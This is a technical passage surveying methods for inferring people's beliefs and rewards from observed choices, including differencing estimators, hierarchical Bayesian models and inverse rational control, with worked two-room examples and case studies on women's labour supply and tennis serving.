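This leaves two unknowns, the beliefs and the changes in value. A second equation comes from the soft-optimal formula, under which V equals the Q of any action minus the log of the probability of choosing it. Applying this to the reference action and again subtracting the previous year gives

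Vₜ(s) − Vₜ₋₁(s) = −[log πₜ(b|s) − log πₜ₋₁(b|s)] + γ Σ T(s'|s,b) [Vₜ₊₁(s') − Vₜ(s')].

The analyst solves the first equation for the changes in value and substitutes the result into the second, which leaves only beliefs and choice probabilities. A change in value affects how often people choose the reference action that year and, by an amount that depends on their beliefs, their choices the year before. Comparing the two effects gives the scale that was missing in the two rooms.

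The method requires two rank assumptions. First, people's beliefs about at least one action must differ enough from their beliefs about the reference action for the analyst to solve the first equation. With J states, this means that the (J − 1) × (J − 1) matrix of differences between the two sets of beliefs must be invertible. Second, choices must change over time in varied enough ways that the equations for different years don't repeat one another. The analyst can check the second assumption in the data because it involves only choice probabilities.

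The remaining unknowns are the 2(J − 1)² entries of two matrices of that size. Each run of three consecutive years gives J − 1 equations, so the analyst needs 2(J − 1) such runs. Because the runs can overlap, 2J years of data are enough, or six years when there are three states.

The analyst must still know what people believe about the reference action in one state, because the equations give only differences between beliefs. If a person became more optimistic by the same amount about every action in every state, all their options would look better to the same degree and their choices wouldn't change. If the analyst knows people's beliefs about the reference action in every state, J + 1 years are enough.

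To illustrate where people may be well informed, An and colleagues cite Heimer and colleagues' finding that survival beliefs match official statistics at age 68. But in the 2015 version of that research, 68-year-olds overestimated their chance of living to 78. Even an anchor that holds for one survey question may fail for a similar one.

If people's decisions have no end date, their choices in a given state stay the same from year to year, so comparing years provides no information. An and colleagues then use an additional variable that people forecast correctly, such as an economy-wide price. It must move independently of the other state variable and have a linear effect on the reward. Comparing choices at evenly spaced values of this variable cancels out the reward, as comparing years did. In this case the analyst must know everything people believe about one action, so the method still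 assumes rational expectations for part of the problem.

### How much choices change

This method would not work with the original two rooms. Room A is worth 1 more than room B however much time is left, so persons 1 and 2 would make the same choices at every step until the last.

Suppose instead that person 1 thinks leaving room B works only half the time, while the other actions work 90% of the time. Person 1 then stays in A 61.13% of the time with four steps still to come, 61.11% with three, 60.97% with two and 59.87% with one. In principle, the beliefs can be recovered from these percentages, but it would take around 50 million choices at each step to be confident that the first two differ. People's choices change more from year to year if they are patient and expect their circumstances to change slowly. Even so, an analyst who uses this method should check how large the changes are as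 well as whether the matrix has an inverse.

### Hidden types

An and colleagues extend the method to a population with a known number of hidden types, where each type has its own beliefs and reward and nobody changes type. The analyst first works out how often each type chooses each action, without knowing who belongs to which type.

To see how this is possible, take a group in which half the people work in 80% of years and the other half in 20%, and ignore their incomes for simplicity. In any year half the group is working, as it would be if everyone were the same. But if everyone were the same, knowing that someone worked last year wouldn't help us predict whether they will work next year, and here it does. We can cross-tabulate last year's choice against next year's:

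| | Worked in both years | Worked only last year | Worked only next year | Worked in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% |
| Those also working this year, as a share of everyone | 26% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Each type contributes to the second row in proportion to its chance of working this year. If we write each row as a two-by-two matrix and multiply the second by the inverse of the first, the eigenvalues of the product are 0.8 and 0.2, which are the two types' chances of working.

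The full method repeats this for each combination of this year's state and next year's. The types must differ in how often they choose some action. To match a type in one state with the same type in another, the analyst also needs a rule for ranking the types, such as that one type is always more likely to work. The calculation needs more years of data because it uses choices from before and after the year in question.

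The analyst then applies the differencing method to each type separately, so the evidence about a type's beliefs comes from how its own choices change over time, not from comparisons with other types. The advantage over the methods in earlier sections is that the analyst can test whether people share a reward instead of having to assume it.

This test can find different preferences where there are none, because An and colleagues recover the rewards by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state, which they acknowledge may not be harmless. Suppose persons 1 and 2 are two types and the analyst has found their beliefs correctly. Setting the reward for leaving to zero gives a reward for staying in A of 0.286 for person 1 and 0.167 for person 2, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that they want different things. It would be better to drop the anchor at this stage and use the equations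 behind the rank condition to check whether any single reward fits both types. This is compatible with the differencing method, which doesn't need the reward anchor to find beliefs.

### Simulations and women's work

An and colleagues tested their method on simulated people who chose between two actions in three states and held partly false beliefs. The true rewards for one of the actions were −2, 0.4 and 2.1 in the three states. An analyst who assumed that the beliefs were correct would estimate about −2.54, 0.24 and 2.56, errors of 27%, 40% and 22%. Increasing the sample from 300 people to 2,500 didn't reduce these errors. With 2,500 people, estimating beliefs along with rewards brought all three reward estimates within 2% of the truth on average. When the simulated people did have correct beliefs, estimating those beliefs instead of assuming they were correct made standard errors only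 about a third larger.

The method was much worse at recovering the beliefs themselves. With 2,500 people and one known belief, the standard errors of the believed probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.39.

An and colleagues then studied whether 1,767 American women aged 39 to 60 chose to work, using 6 to 22 years of data on each. They split household income into three bands at $17,000 and $150,000, and treated 60 as the last age at which women make this decision. They assumed that all the women had the same reward and the same beliefs about how working would affect next year's income. For the anchor, they assumed that women who were working and in the top band had correct beliefs.

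The estimated beliefs are far from the actual probabilities. A woman in the middle band who wasn't working had a 92.1% chance of still being in that band a year later, but her estimated belief about that chance was 55.6%. An, Hu and Xiao (2021), the journal version of the paper, also concludes that workers don't have rational expectations about income.

That may well be true, but some of these estimates are hard to believe. According to the model, women who weren't working and whose households earned over $150,000 thought there was a 45% chance that their income would fall to $17,000 or less within a year. The actual figure was 0.7%. It seems more likely that the model is attributing something else to beliefs.

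The model's predictions suggest how that could happen. For a low-income woman, the predicted chance of working changes by less than 0.01 percentage points between 55 and 56, and by 1.3 points between 59 and 60. Much of the evidence about beliefs must therefore come from the last few years before 60, when women may stop working because of their health or because their husbands have retired. The model assumes that a woman's reward for working depends only on her income band, so it can explain changes in whether she works as she ages only through what she expects.

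The researchers also predicted what would happen if the women had correct beliefs. At 55, the share working would rise from 45.9% to 47.5% in the lowest band and from 63.0% to 64.6% in the middle band, and would fall from 65.0% to 61.2% in the highest. If replacing a belief of 56% with one of 92% changes behavior this little, a small mistake in the model of people's choices can shift the inferred belief by tens of percentage points.

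### Why some assumptions are unavoidable

An and colleagues' result may seem to conflict with a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner includes the person's false beliefs, biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour.

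As a result, whatever an assistant does on someone's behalf, there is a reward function consistent with the evidence under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour doesn't help to find the true one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A planner that just produces the behaviour, combined with a reward of zero, contains hardly anything else, so no explanation can be much shorter. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the true explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so an account in which people want the opposite of what they really want is about as simple as the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim, on the basis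 of a looser argument, that the true explanation is considerably longer than the shortest one, because human biases are numerous and irregular and people disagree about what counts as rational.

Several explanations of this kind fit person 1, who stays in room A 59.9% of the time:

| Explanation of person 1's choices | Value of room A minus room B | Assumption that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A and thinks actions work 90% of the time | 1 | None (this is the true one) |
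| Prefers A more strongly and thinks actions work 70% of the time | 2 | A belief anchor |
| Prefers B and thinks actions work 10% of the time | −1 | People think actions usually work |
| Likes the acts of staying in A and leaving B | 0 | Only the rooms matter |
| Prefers B and tends to pick the worse action | −1 | Soft-optimal choice |
| Wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | Soft-optimal choice |

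The two results are compatible because An and colleagues rule out most planners before they look at any data. In their model, everyone is soft-optimal, with a known discount factor and known noise. Rewards and beliefs don't change, and beliefs are the only unknown part of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward will be enough for data to determine the rest, and An and colleagues give one sufficient set.

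The analyst can't confirm those assumptions from choices alone. If there are spare equations and they don't hold, the analyst can reject the model. But a perfect fit doesn't show that people are soft-optimal, since the habit explanation fits perfectly too. Surveys have the same problem, because answering a question is also behaviour, and treating the answer as sincere requires another assumption about how people work. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions that they didn't get from observation.

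When people systematically plan differently from how the model assumes, the analyst will usually mistake the difference for odd beliefs or odd rewards. This could have happened with the women's income expectations.

### When everyone plays to win

An analyst who knows the reward can infer beliefs more directly from choices, as in the tennis study mentioned earlier. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied how professional players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that every server wants only to win the service game, the run of points for which one player serves. The unknowns are the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does.

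The main analysis covers ten pairings of elite players on hard courts, such as Roger Federer serving to Rafael Nadal, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves each. It uses 32 parameters to describe each server's beliefs, allowing those beliefs to depend on the score and on where the server aimed recently. Another parameter measures the noise in the server's choices.

Servers vary their direction, but the estimated noise was close to zero, which implies that they almost always choose the direction they think is best. They would then vary it only if all three directions seemed about equally good, so the fitted beliefs make the three nearly equal. For most pairings, the points won show that they weren't. Anderson and colleagues calculate that Nadal, who won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, could have won about 92% by choosing better directions if Djokovic didn't adapt.

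The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the servers were planning, which couldn't be determined from the reward alone. If servers plan for the whole game, all ten must be too pessimistic about their chances. Andre Agassi won 87% of his service games against Pete Sampras, but the beliefs that best explain his serves under this assumption imply that he would win only 72%. If servers think only about the current point, the fitted beliefs imply win rates close to the real ones.

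The researchers compared three models of planning with a purely statistical description of the serves and points. Planning for the whole game fitted one pairing best, planning for the current point fitted four best, and considering only the current serve fitted three best. The statistical description fitted the other two best.

Anderson and colleagues attribute the poor choices mainly to false beliefs rather than short-sightedness, because a server with accurate beliefs who thought only about the current point would win almost as many games as one who planned for the whole game. This is a good argument about why servers lose points they could have won, but it doesn't show exactly what they believe. The model uses the same probabilities to explain where players served and whether they won the point, so the estimates are a compromise between what servers believed and what was true. They probably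 make the beliefs look more accurate than they were.

If the servers do plan for the whole game, their pessimism is a shared bias. An analyst who didn't know the reward and assumed that servers were right on average would have missed it.

Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that players may know things that the data don't record, such as how tired they are. The assumed objective could also be slightly wrong. If a player sometimes chooses an easier serve to save energy for later in the match, and the model leaves out that reason, the analyst would attribute the choice to a false belief about where to serve.

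## Fitting a hierarchical model

An analyst who has neither surveyed beliefs nor a belief to use as an anchor can start from a prior distribution over what people believe. In a hierarchical model, the analyst estimates part of that prior from the data. Everyone shares one reward, and each person has their own belief about the dynamics, drawn from a population distribution. The analyst estimates the mean and spread of this distribution jointly with the reward and the individual beliefs. This partial pooling moves each person's estimated belief towards the population average, and moves it further when that person's choices are weak evidence about their belief.

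### How far an estimate moves

Suppose a person's own choices suggest a believed control of 0.9, with a variance of 0.04. In the population, believed control has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.01. If both distributions are normal, the best combined estimate weights each number by one over its variance:

(0.9/0.04 + 0.6/0.01) / (1/0.04 + 1/0.01) = (22.5 + 60) / (25 + 100) = 0.66.

The person's own data get only a fifth of the weight. *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020) uses the same kind of weighting to estimate how much each of several demonstrators cares about the features in a shared list.

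In the two-room example, if we knew that room A was worth 1 more than room B, we would need about 420 recorded choices to get a variance of 0.04. The table shows what happens to the same estimate of 0.9 with more or less data.

| Choices recorded | Variance of the person's own estimate | Weight on the person's own data | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.4 | 2% | 0.61 |
| 420 | 0.04 | 20% | 0.66 |
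| 4,200 | 0.004 | 71% | 0.81 |
| 42,000 | 0.0004 | 96% | 0.89 |

Pooling helps most for people with little data. Across the population, it cuts the average squared error by 98% for people with 42 choices, by 80% for those with 420 and by 29% for those with 4,200.

Pooling can make estimates worse for people far from the average. If someone's believed control really is 0.9 and we have 420 of their choices, the combined estimate will average 0.66, and its squared error will be about 50% larger than if we had used their data alone. Pooling makes the estimate worse for anyone more than about 0.245 from the mean, which is about one person in 70 in a normal population with this spread.

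The loss can be much more common if the population isn't normal. Suppose nine people in ten have a believed control of 0.7, and the tenth has −0.3 because they think the actions usually do the opposite of what they should. The mean is still 0.6, but the variance is now 0.09. An analyst who fits a normal distribution to 420 choices from each person will estimate the minority's believed control at −0.02 on average, and will conclude that these people think their actions make no difference.

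The combined estimates also make people look more alike than they are. In the first example, where each person makes 420 choices, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.045 across people, while the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.1. To find out how much people differ, the analyst should use the estimated spread of the population, not the spread of the individual estimates.

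### The procedure

1. Choose a form for beliefs that has few parameters. Write φᵢ for person i's parameters and T(φᵢ) for the dynamics belief they produce. In the two rooms, φᵢ can be log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the believed chance that an action works. In a larger problem, we might mix the true dynamics P with pure chance:

   T(s'|s,a) = cᵢ P(s'|s,a) + (1 − cᵢ)/n.

Here cᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and person i thinks that with probability 1 − cᵢ the next state is picked at random from the n states. This form can't represent anyone who thinks the world is more predictable than it is.

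2. Write down the population distribution, for example

   φᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

   Persons 1 and 2 have φ of 2.20 and 0.85. Working with φ instead of pᵢ keeps every believed chance between 0 and 1.

3. Set priors on the shared reward θ, the population mean μ and the spread τ. In the two rooms, θ is just the value gap. It might have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and τ the positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. For μ, a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would imply that the typical person thinks the actions work somewhere between 60% and 91% of the time. Since choices alone leave the scale of the reward open, the analyst should have reasons for this last prior that they could defend to a sceptic.

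4. Solve each person's planning problem for any trial values of θ and φᵢ, as with surveyed beliefs but with T(φᵢ) in place of the reported belief. The posterior distribution is then

   p(θ, μ, τ, φ | data) ∝ p(θ) p(μ) p(τ) Πᵢ [ p(φᵢ|μ,τ) Πₜ π(aᵢₜ|sᵢₜ; θ, T(φᵢ)) ].

This assumes that everyone has the same noise level λ. If some people choose more noisily than others, the model will underestimate how much control they believe they have.

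5. Sample from the posterior, or find its peak. A sampler can take turns. It updates each φᵢ using only person i's choices, then μ and τ, which requires no planning, and then θ using everybody's choices. An analyst who prefers to optimise shouldn't maximise over the φᵢ and τ together, because the posterior density grows without limit as τ shrinks to zero and every φᵢ moves to μ. The remedy is to average over each person's possible beliefs first, and then maximise over θ, μ and τ.

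6. Check the fit. Simulate choices from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones on features that the model could get wrong. In the two rooms, for example, the model implies that each person's log-odds of staying in A and in B add up to zero. If they don't, people probably care about the actions themselves.

### Letting rewards vary a little

Few groups share exactly the same reward, so we can instead give each person i their own reward θᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation ω. The likelihood is the same as before, except that person i plans with θᵢ.

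In the two rooms, the log-odds of staying in A are half the product of believed control and the value gap. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Suppose the logarithm of believed control has a variance of 0.09 across people, the logarithm of the gap has a variance of 0.01, and the two are unrelated. If someone's log-odds are twice the typical value, the model attributes 90% of the difference (on the log scale) to their belief and 10% to their reward. It estimates their believed control at 1.87 times the typical value and their gap at 1.07 times.

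If both variances were 0.05, the model would put each at 1.41 times the typical value and would fit the choices equally well. The data determine only the total of 0.1, so the analyst has to choose ω or learn it from something else, such as a survey of beliefs. Fixing ω at a small value is still useful because it shows how much the conclusions depend on assuming that everyone wants exactly the same thing. A later section drops the assumption that rewards and beliefs are unrelated.

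### Priors over tasks and experts

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, fitted a hierarchical model of this kind, with rewards in place of beliefs. Each demonstration has its own reward and policy, both drawn from a common distribution that the analyst learns from all the demonstrations. The demonstrations can come from one expert attempting several tasks or from several experts attempting the same task.

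They tried two ways of linking the reward to the policy. In the first, the demonstrator follows a softmax policy, and the analyst puts separate priors on the reward and the noise. They call the softmax form "awkward and hard to justify", so in the second the analyst puts a prior on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. The analyst first infers which policies could have produced the demonstration and then infers which rewards would make those policies nearly optimal.

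All the demonstrators were simulated. One experiment divided 10 demonstrations among 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks on a short chain of states. The hierarchical model's advantage over imitating the demonstrators grew with the number of tasks. In another experiment, each of 20 random problems had its own reward and a single demonstration of 50 steps. A model that assumed one reward for all of them could still produce better policies than the demonstrators', but the hierarchical model did better still. Its advantage grew as the number of tasks increased, while the model with one reward slowly got worse.

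This is good evidence for partial pooling over complete pooling when people's rewards differ. It is probably a best case, since Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew the rewards in the second experiment from a hierarchical distribution like the one they were fitting. They also gave every demonstrator the same dynamics, so the demonstrators did not differ in their beliefs.

The simplest sampling algorithm draws parameters from the prior and weights each draw by how well it fits the data. In the experiments, it became very inefficient with the softmax model when demonstrations were long, presumably because hardly any draws from the prior fit that much data.

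### A prior on accuracy

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an expert's reward and dynamics belief together, and use the prior to express how accurate they think the belief is. They choose both to maximise the average, over the recorded steps, of

log π(a|s) + w log T(s'|s,a),

where s' is the state that actually came next. The first term measures how well the reward and belief explain the expert's choices. The second is larger when the belief gave a high probability to what then happened. With w = 0 the belief is free, and as w grows it approaches the true dynamics as estimated from the data.

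Wei and colleagues include the second term because choices alone can't distinguish a high reward from false optimism. They illustrate this with a simulated expert who crosses a grid of 25 squares to reach the top right-hand corner, recorded on 100 trips of 50 steps. The reward is a set of weights that add up to one, and the true reward puts all the weight on the corner. With w = 0.001, the estimated weight on the corner was 0.21, and much of the rest was scattered over distant squares. With w = 0.5 it was 0.43, and nearly all the rest was on squares close by. Raising w to 10 made little difference (0.41). The usual method, which estimates the dynamics first and the reward afterwards, produced a weight of 0.36. With the smallest w, the estimated belief also included diagonal moves that the grid doesn't allow, and these tended to point towards the goal.

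They tested the method on three simulated robots, with three datasets for each and ten expert demonstrations. Two versions of the method outperformed the alternatives in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. These scores measure how well the robots moved, not whether the inferred beliefs were right. When w is large, the method makes the estimated dynamics pessimistic about actions that are missing from the data, which makes the robot cautious. An analyst using the method to study people shouldn't interpret that pessimism as something those people believe.

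Each dataset came from a single kind of expert, so this study had no group of people with different beliefs either. The two rooms show what might happen with such a group. Suppose the actions really work 90% of the time, and we fit person 2 alone. A belief of 90% and a value gap of 0.5 explain person 2's choices perfectly, and no belief is more accurate. The method will therefore return those values for any positive w, even though person 2 really believes 70% and has a gap of 1.

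Suppose we fit persons 1 and 2 together with a shared gap and a very small w. Person 1's believed control has to be twice person 2's, so they can't both be right. The best compromise is a gap of 0.93 and beliefs of 93% and 72%, which is close to the truth. Sharing the reward helps a lot here, but only because person 1 happens to be right. If the two believed 70% and 60% instead, the method would still return beliefs of 93% and 72%, with a gap of 0.47.

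### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists have developed methods, called inverse rational control, for inferring one individual's beliefs and rewards together. They assume that an animal or person acts rationally given their own model of the task, which may be wrong. They also allow for subjects who can't see the state directly and must keep a running estimate of it.

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an animal that moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears. Coloured lights give unreliable hints about whether a box contains food, and travelling or pressing the button that opens a box reduces the animal's reward. The animal understands how the task works but is wrong about its parameters. In the first box, for instance, food appears with a probability of 0.15 per step, but the animal believes the probability is 0.2.

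From 5,000 steps of behaviour, Wu and colleagues recovered the animal's beliefs and costs fairly closely, but with errors that offset each other. The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the original did, but it also had a higher cost of pressing the button. In simulation, it chose each action about as often as the original and waited about as long between presses, so comparing their behaviour wouldn't have revealed the errors.

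*Learning vs. minding* derives a similar trade-off exactly, for someone learning to control a moving object. *Learning vs. minding* describes the object's position x by ẋ = ax + bu, where u is the person's effort. The person believes that a is really εa, where ε is the proportion they have learned. They dislike squared distance from the target with weight q and squared effort with weight r. Their best response is

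u = −x [εa + √(ε²a² + b²q/r)] / b.

When a = −1 and b = q = 1, someone who has learned the dynamics fully and has r = 1 will apply an effort of −0.414x. Someone who has learned half of the dynamics and minds effort 71% more (r ≈ 1.71) will apply the same effort, so more data from the same task can't separate them.

Later work uses a navigation task in virtual reality. A target, the "firefly", flashes briefly on the ground, and the subject steers without landmarks to where it was. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, recovered the known parameters of simulated subjects from 500 short trips. Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, applied the approach to monkeys.

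Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024) then applied it to 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*. They inferred about ten parameters for each person, including how strongly the person thought the joystick moved and turned them and how much the person minded using it. The participants differed in their beliefs, but also in their preferences. The difference between the groups on any single parameter was small compared with the uncertainty, but a weighted combination of the parameters separated the groups better. How strongly people thought the joystick turned them contributed most to this combination, and how much they minded turning was also important.

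A person will push the joystick harder if they think it has less effect, or if they mind the effort less. This is probably part of why no single parameter was decisive. The separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a combination of ten parameters chosen to separate 39 people will separate them to some extent even if the groups don't differ. Testing the same combination on new participants would be more convincing.

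Chen and colleagues don't describe a population distribution. Adding one would make the individual estimates more precise. But a single population mean would pull the two groups' estimates towards each other and hide part of the difference between the groups, so each group should have its own mean.

### Whether the data or the prior decided

A hierarchical model always gives an estimate, even when the data contain no information about the quantity being estimated. One can check how much the data contributed by fitting the model to more and more people and seeing whether the uncertainty keeps shrinking.

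Suppose the analyst's prior for the logarithm of the value gap has a standard deviation of 1, or a factor of nearly three either way. The prior for the logarithm of the typical believed control has a standard deviation of 0.3, or about 30% either way. People's log-odds of staying in A vary around the typical value with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the same logarithmic scale, including sampling error. As people are added, the uncertainty falls as follows.

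| People | Standard deviation for the typical log-odds | Standard deviation for the value gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The uncertainty about typical behaviour keeps falling, but the standard deviation of the gap stops falling at 0.29. The data determined the product of the gap and the believed control, and the rest of the precision came from the prior on beliefs. The 71% fall in the gap's standard deviation between the first and last rows therefore doesn't show that the data determined the gap.

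Changing that prior confirms this. Halving its central value for believed control raises the estimated gap by 89%, even with 1,000 people, and the model fits just as well. The estimate that person 1 believes in twice as much control as person 2 hardly changes, because it comes from the data. Varying the priors on beliefs as well as the prior on the reward is important because the reported estimate may depend on another parameter's prior.

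The analyst should also fit the model to simulated people whose parameters are known. In a common version, the analyst draws the parameters from the prior, simulates choices, fits the model, and repeats this a few hundred times. The 90% intervals should then contain the true values about 90% of the time. This check is good at catching programming mistakes, but a model can pass it even when the data give no information about the parameters, because the true values were drawn from the same prior the model uses.

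A harder test is to simulate data with parameters the analyst expects the model to estimate badly. For example, we could simulate two people with a gap of 1 and believed controls of 0.8 and 0.4, and two more with a gap of 2 and believed controls of 0.4 and 0.2. Both pairs make the same choices equally often, so the model's estimates will be roughly the same for both and must be wrong for at least one. The analyst can run the same test for any suspected trade-off, such as the one between food beliefs and button costs in the foraging task.

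### Several answers and swapped labels

The posterior can have more than one peak. In the two rooms, a gap of −1 with believed controls of −0.8 and −0.4 fits the choices of persons 1 and 2 as well as the true values do. To move between the peaks, a sampler would have to pass through values that predict random choices, which fit badly if there are a lot of data. It will probably stay near the peak where it started and give a precise answer. Wu and colleagues' algorithm has a similar weakness, since each step improves the fit but it may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

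As a precaution, analysts usually run the sampler from several very different starting points. If the runs end in different places, the analyst should report all of the results, because averaging a gap of 1 and a gap of −1 gives 0, which describes nobody. The share of runs that reach each peak is only weak evidence of which peak is right. In this example the two peaks fit the data equally well, so if the prior makes it 19 times as likely that people prefer room A and think the actions usually work, the posterior odds will also be 19 to 1.

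Another kind of duplicate appears when the population consists of types. With a confident type and a doubtful type, swapping the labels doesn't change the fit, and with three types there are six equivalent labellings. If a sampler switches between labellings, averaging its draws can turn the two types' believed controls of 0.8 and 0.4 into 0.6 for both. The analyst can prevent this by requiring the first type to have the higher believed control. If the types overlap a lot, it is safer to report quantities that don't depend on the labels, such as the probability that two particular people are of the same type.

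### The cost of planning

In the two rooms we can solve the planning problem by hand, but in larger problems solving it takes up most of the computing time. The standard fast method needs only a few steps, but Rawat and Rust note that the work per step grows with the cube of the number of states. With 400 states, one step takes about 64 million operations. If we draw 10,000 samples and each sample requires five steps for each of 1,000 people, a computer that performs 100 billion operations a second will take about nine hours. With 4,000 states it will take about a year.

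If each person's belief has only one parameter, the analyst can solve the problem for 50 values of that parameter and interpolate between them, which takes one-twentieth of the computation needed to solve it for 1,000 people. This stops helping with two parameters, because a grid with 50 values of each has 2,500 points.

Other methods avoid solving each problem completely. Rawat and Rust describe samplers that improve the value function a little with every draw instead of recomputing it. They also cite a 2026 method that has no inner planning loop and runs up to a thousand times faster. An older shortcut estimates people's policies directly from their choices and then solves a few linear equations once. It would help less here, because the equations change whenever the trial belief does, and few people make enough choices for a good estimate of their own policy.

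Kwon and colleagues do the planning in advance. They train one neural network on randomly drawn tasks and give it the belief and reward parameters as inputs, so that it learns to act well for any combination. After training, they can evaluate new parameters without planning again. Wei and colleagues object that this only works if the analyst knows the range of possible tasks beforehand. The network may also plan badly for some combinations, and the fit may then attribute its mistakes to people's beliefs. The analyst can check for this by solving a simplified version of the task exactly for a few combinations and comparing the resulting policies with the network's.

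## The reverse assumption: shared beliefs and different rewards

The shared-belief model gives a group one set of beliefs and lets its members' rewards vary, whereas the hierarchical models above mostly do the reverse. It suits newcomers who misunderstand a device in the same way but have different goals for it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two examples of misunderstandings that many people seem to share: people tend to underestimate the inertia of moving objects and to overestimate their control over chance events.

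### What a second goal adds

Suppose an experimenter in the two-room example pays two newcomers for time spent in room A. A step there is worth 1 more than a step in room B to the first newcomer and 2 more to the second. If they think all the actions work equally often, their value gaps are also 1 and 2. Their log-odds of staying in A are 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing each person's log-odds by half their value gap gives a believed control of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the first and 0.8/1 = 0.8 for the second, so a single belief explains both newcomers' choices.

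If the second newcomer's log-odds had been 0.6, that estimate would also have been 0.6, and the analyst would have had to conclude that either the two hold different beliefs or the payment mattered less to the second newcomer than the experimenter intended. We would need about 4,100 choices from each of them in room A to have an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy at the 5% level. The check also can't detect an error in the scale of the rewards, because with gaps of 2 and 4 the two estimates would still agree, at 0.4.

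In a larger problem, each person gives one equation for each comparison between two actions a and b in a state:

γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] Vᵢ(s') = λ × (person i's log-odds of a over b) − [rᵢ(s,a) − rᵢ(s,b)].

The belief T is the same in everyone's equation, but each person i has their own reward rᵢ and weights the belief by their own value function Vᵢ. Suppose pressing a button instead of waiting changes the believed chances of three next states. Someone who values only the first state reveals the change in its chance, and someone who values only the second does the same for the second. The third change follows because the changes sum to zero. With n states, finding all the changes takes n − 1 people whose value functions differ enough. The two newcomers' value functions are proportional, so the second newcomer's equation can only be used to check the first's.

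The left-hand side shrinks as γ falls, so impatient people's choices reveal little about their beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves an extreme version of this. If agents always choose optimally and their goals concern only the next step, their choices put no limits on the transition probabilities.

### Knowing the rewards isn't knowing the values

An experimenter who assigns goals knows people's rewards, but not their value functions, which depend on the unknown belief. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, works out how much this costs. Suppose we know the best actions under every possible reward for states and actions. Two beliefs T and T* give the same best actions in all these cases exactly when there is an invertible matrix L, with rows that sum to one, such that

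T*(·|s,a) = [T(·|s,a) + (1/γ) × (row s of L − I)] L⁻¹

for every state and action. The matrix L converts the value function under T into the one under T*. If T gives every next state some chance, n(n − 1) numbers in the belief remain free.

Soft-optimal choices don't reduce this ambiguity, although they contain more information than a list of best actions. A soft-optimal policy depends only on the differences Q(s,a) − V(s), and replacing T with T* and V with LV leaves these unchanged for every action.

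In the two-room example, someone who thinks staying always works and leaving works two times in three makes exactly the same choices, under any such reward, as someone who thinks every action works nine times in ten. If room A is worth 1 more per step, the first person's value gap is 1.2, and staying raises their believed chance of being in A by 2/3. Their log-odds of staying are therefore 0.5 × 2/3 × 1.2 = 0.4. If room A is worth 2 more, the log-odds are 0.8. Both newcomers could hold the first person's belief, so the estimate of 0.8 for their control came partly from our assumption that they think all actions work equally often.

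With ten states and four actions, 90 of the 360 numbers in an unrestricted belief stay free however many people we add. Twelve people with known rewards give us as many equations as unknowns, but the equations still don't determine the belief. To determine it, the analyst can restrict the belief to a few parameters, as we did in the two rooms, or use rewards that depend on where an action leads. A payment of 1 for each successful exit from room A works like a bet. It adds 0.9 to the expected reward for leaving if the person thinks leaving works 90% of the time, but only 0.67 if they think it works two times in three. Batra proves that rewards of this kind determine the believed effects of every action in any state with at least two actions.

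### Learning one internal model from several tasks

Researchers were inferring beliefs from actions with known goals before this theory existed. In *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012) had 25 people learn which way each of a spaceship's buttons moved it, then plan flights to given destinations. In 73% of flight plans, the beliefs inferred from the button presses matched the beliefs participants reported. The method selects from a list of candidate beliefs, and its prior can give more weight to common misconceptions. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) studied monkeys using a brain-machine interface and found that a mismatch between the monkeys' internal models and the real interface explained roughly 65% of movement errors.

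Reddy and colleagues extended the idea to larger problems by fitting a single internal model to several tasks with known rewards. Let i now number the tasks. Each task has its own Qᵢ, and all the tasks share T. The method maximises

Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a|s), subject to Qᵢ(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) [Rᵢ(s,a,s') + γVᵢ(s')] for every i, s and a.

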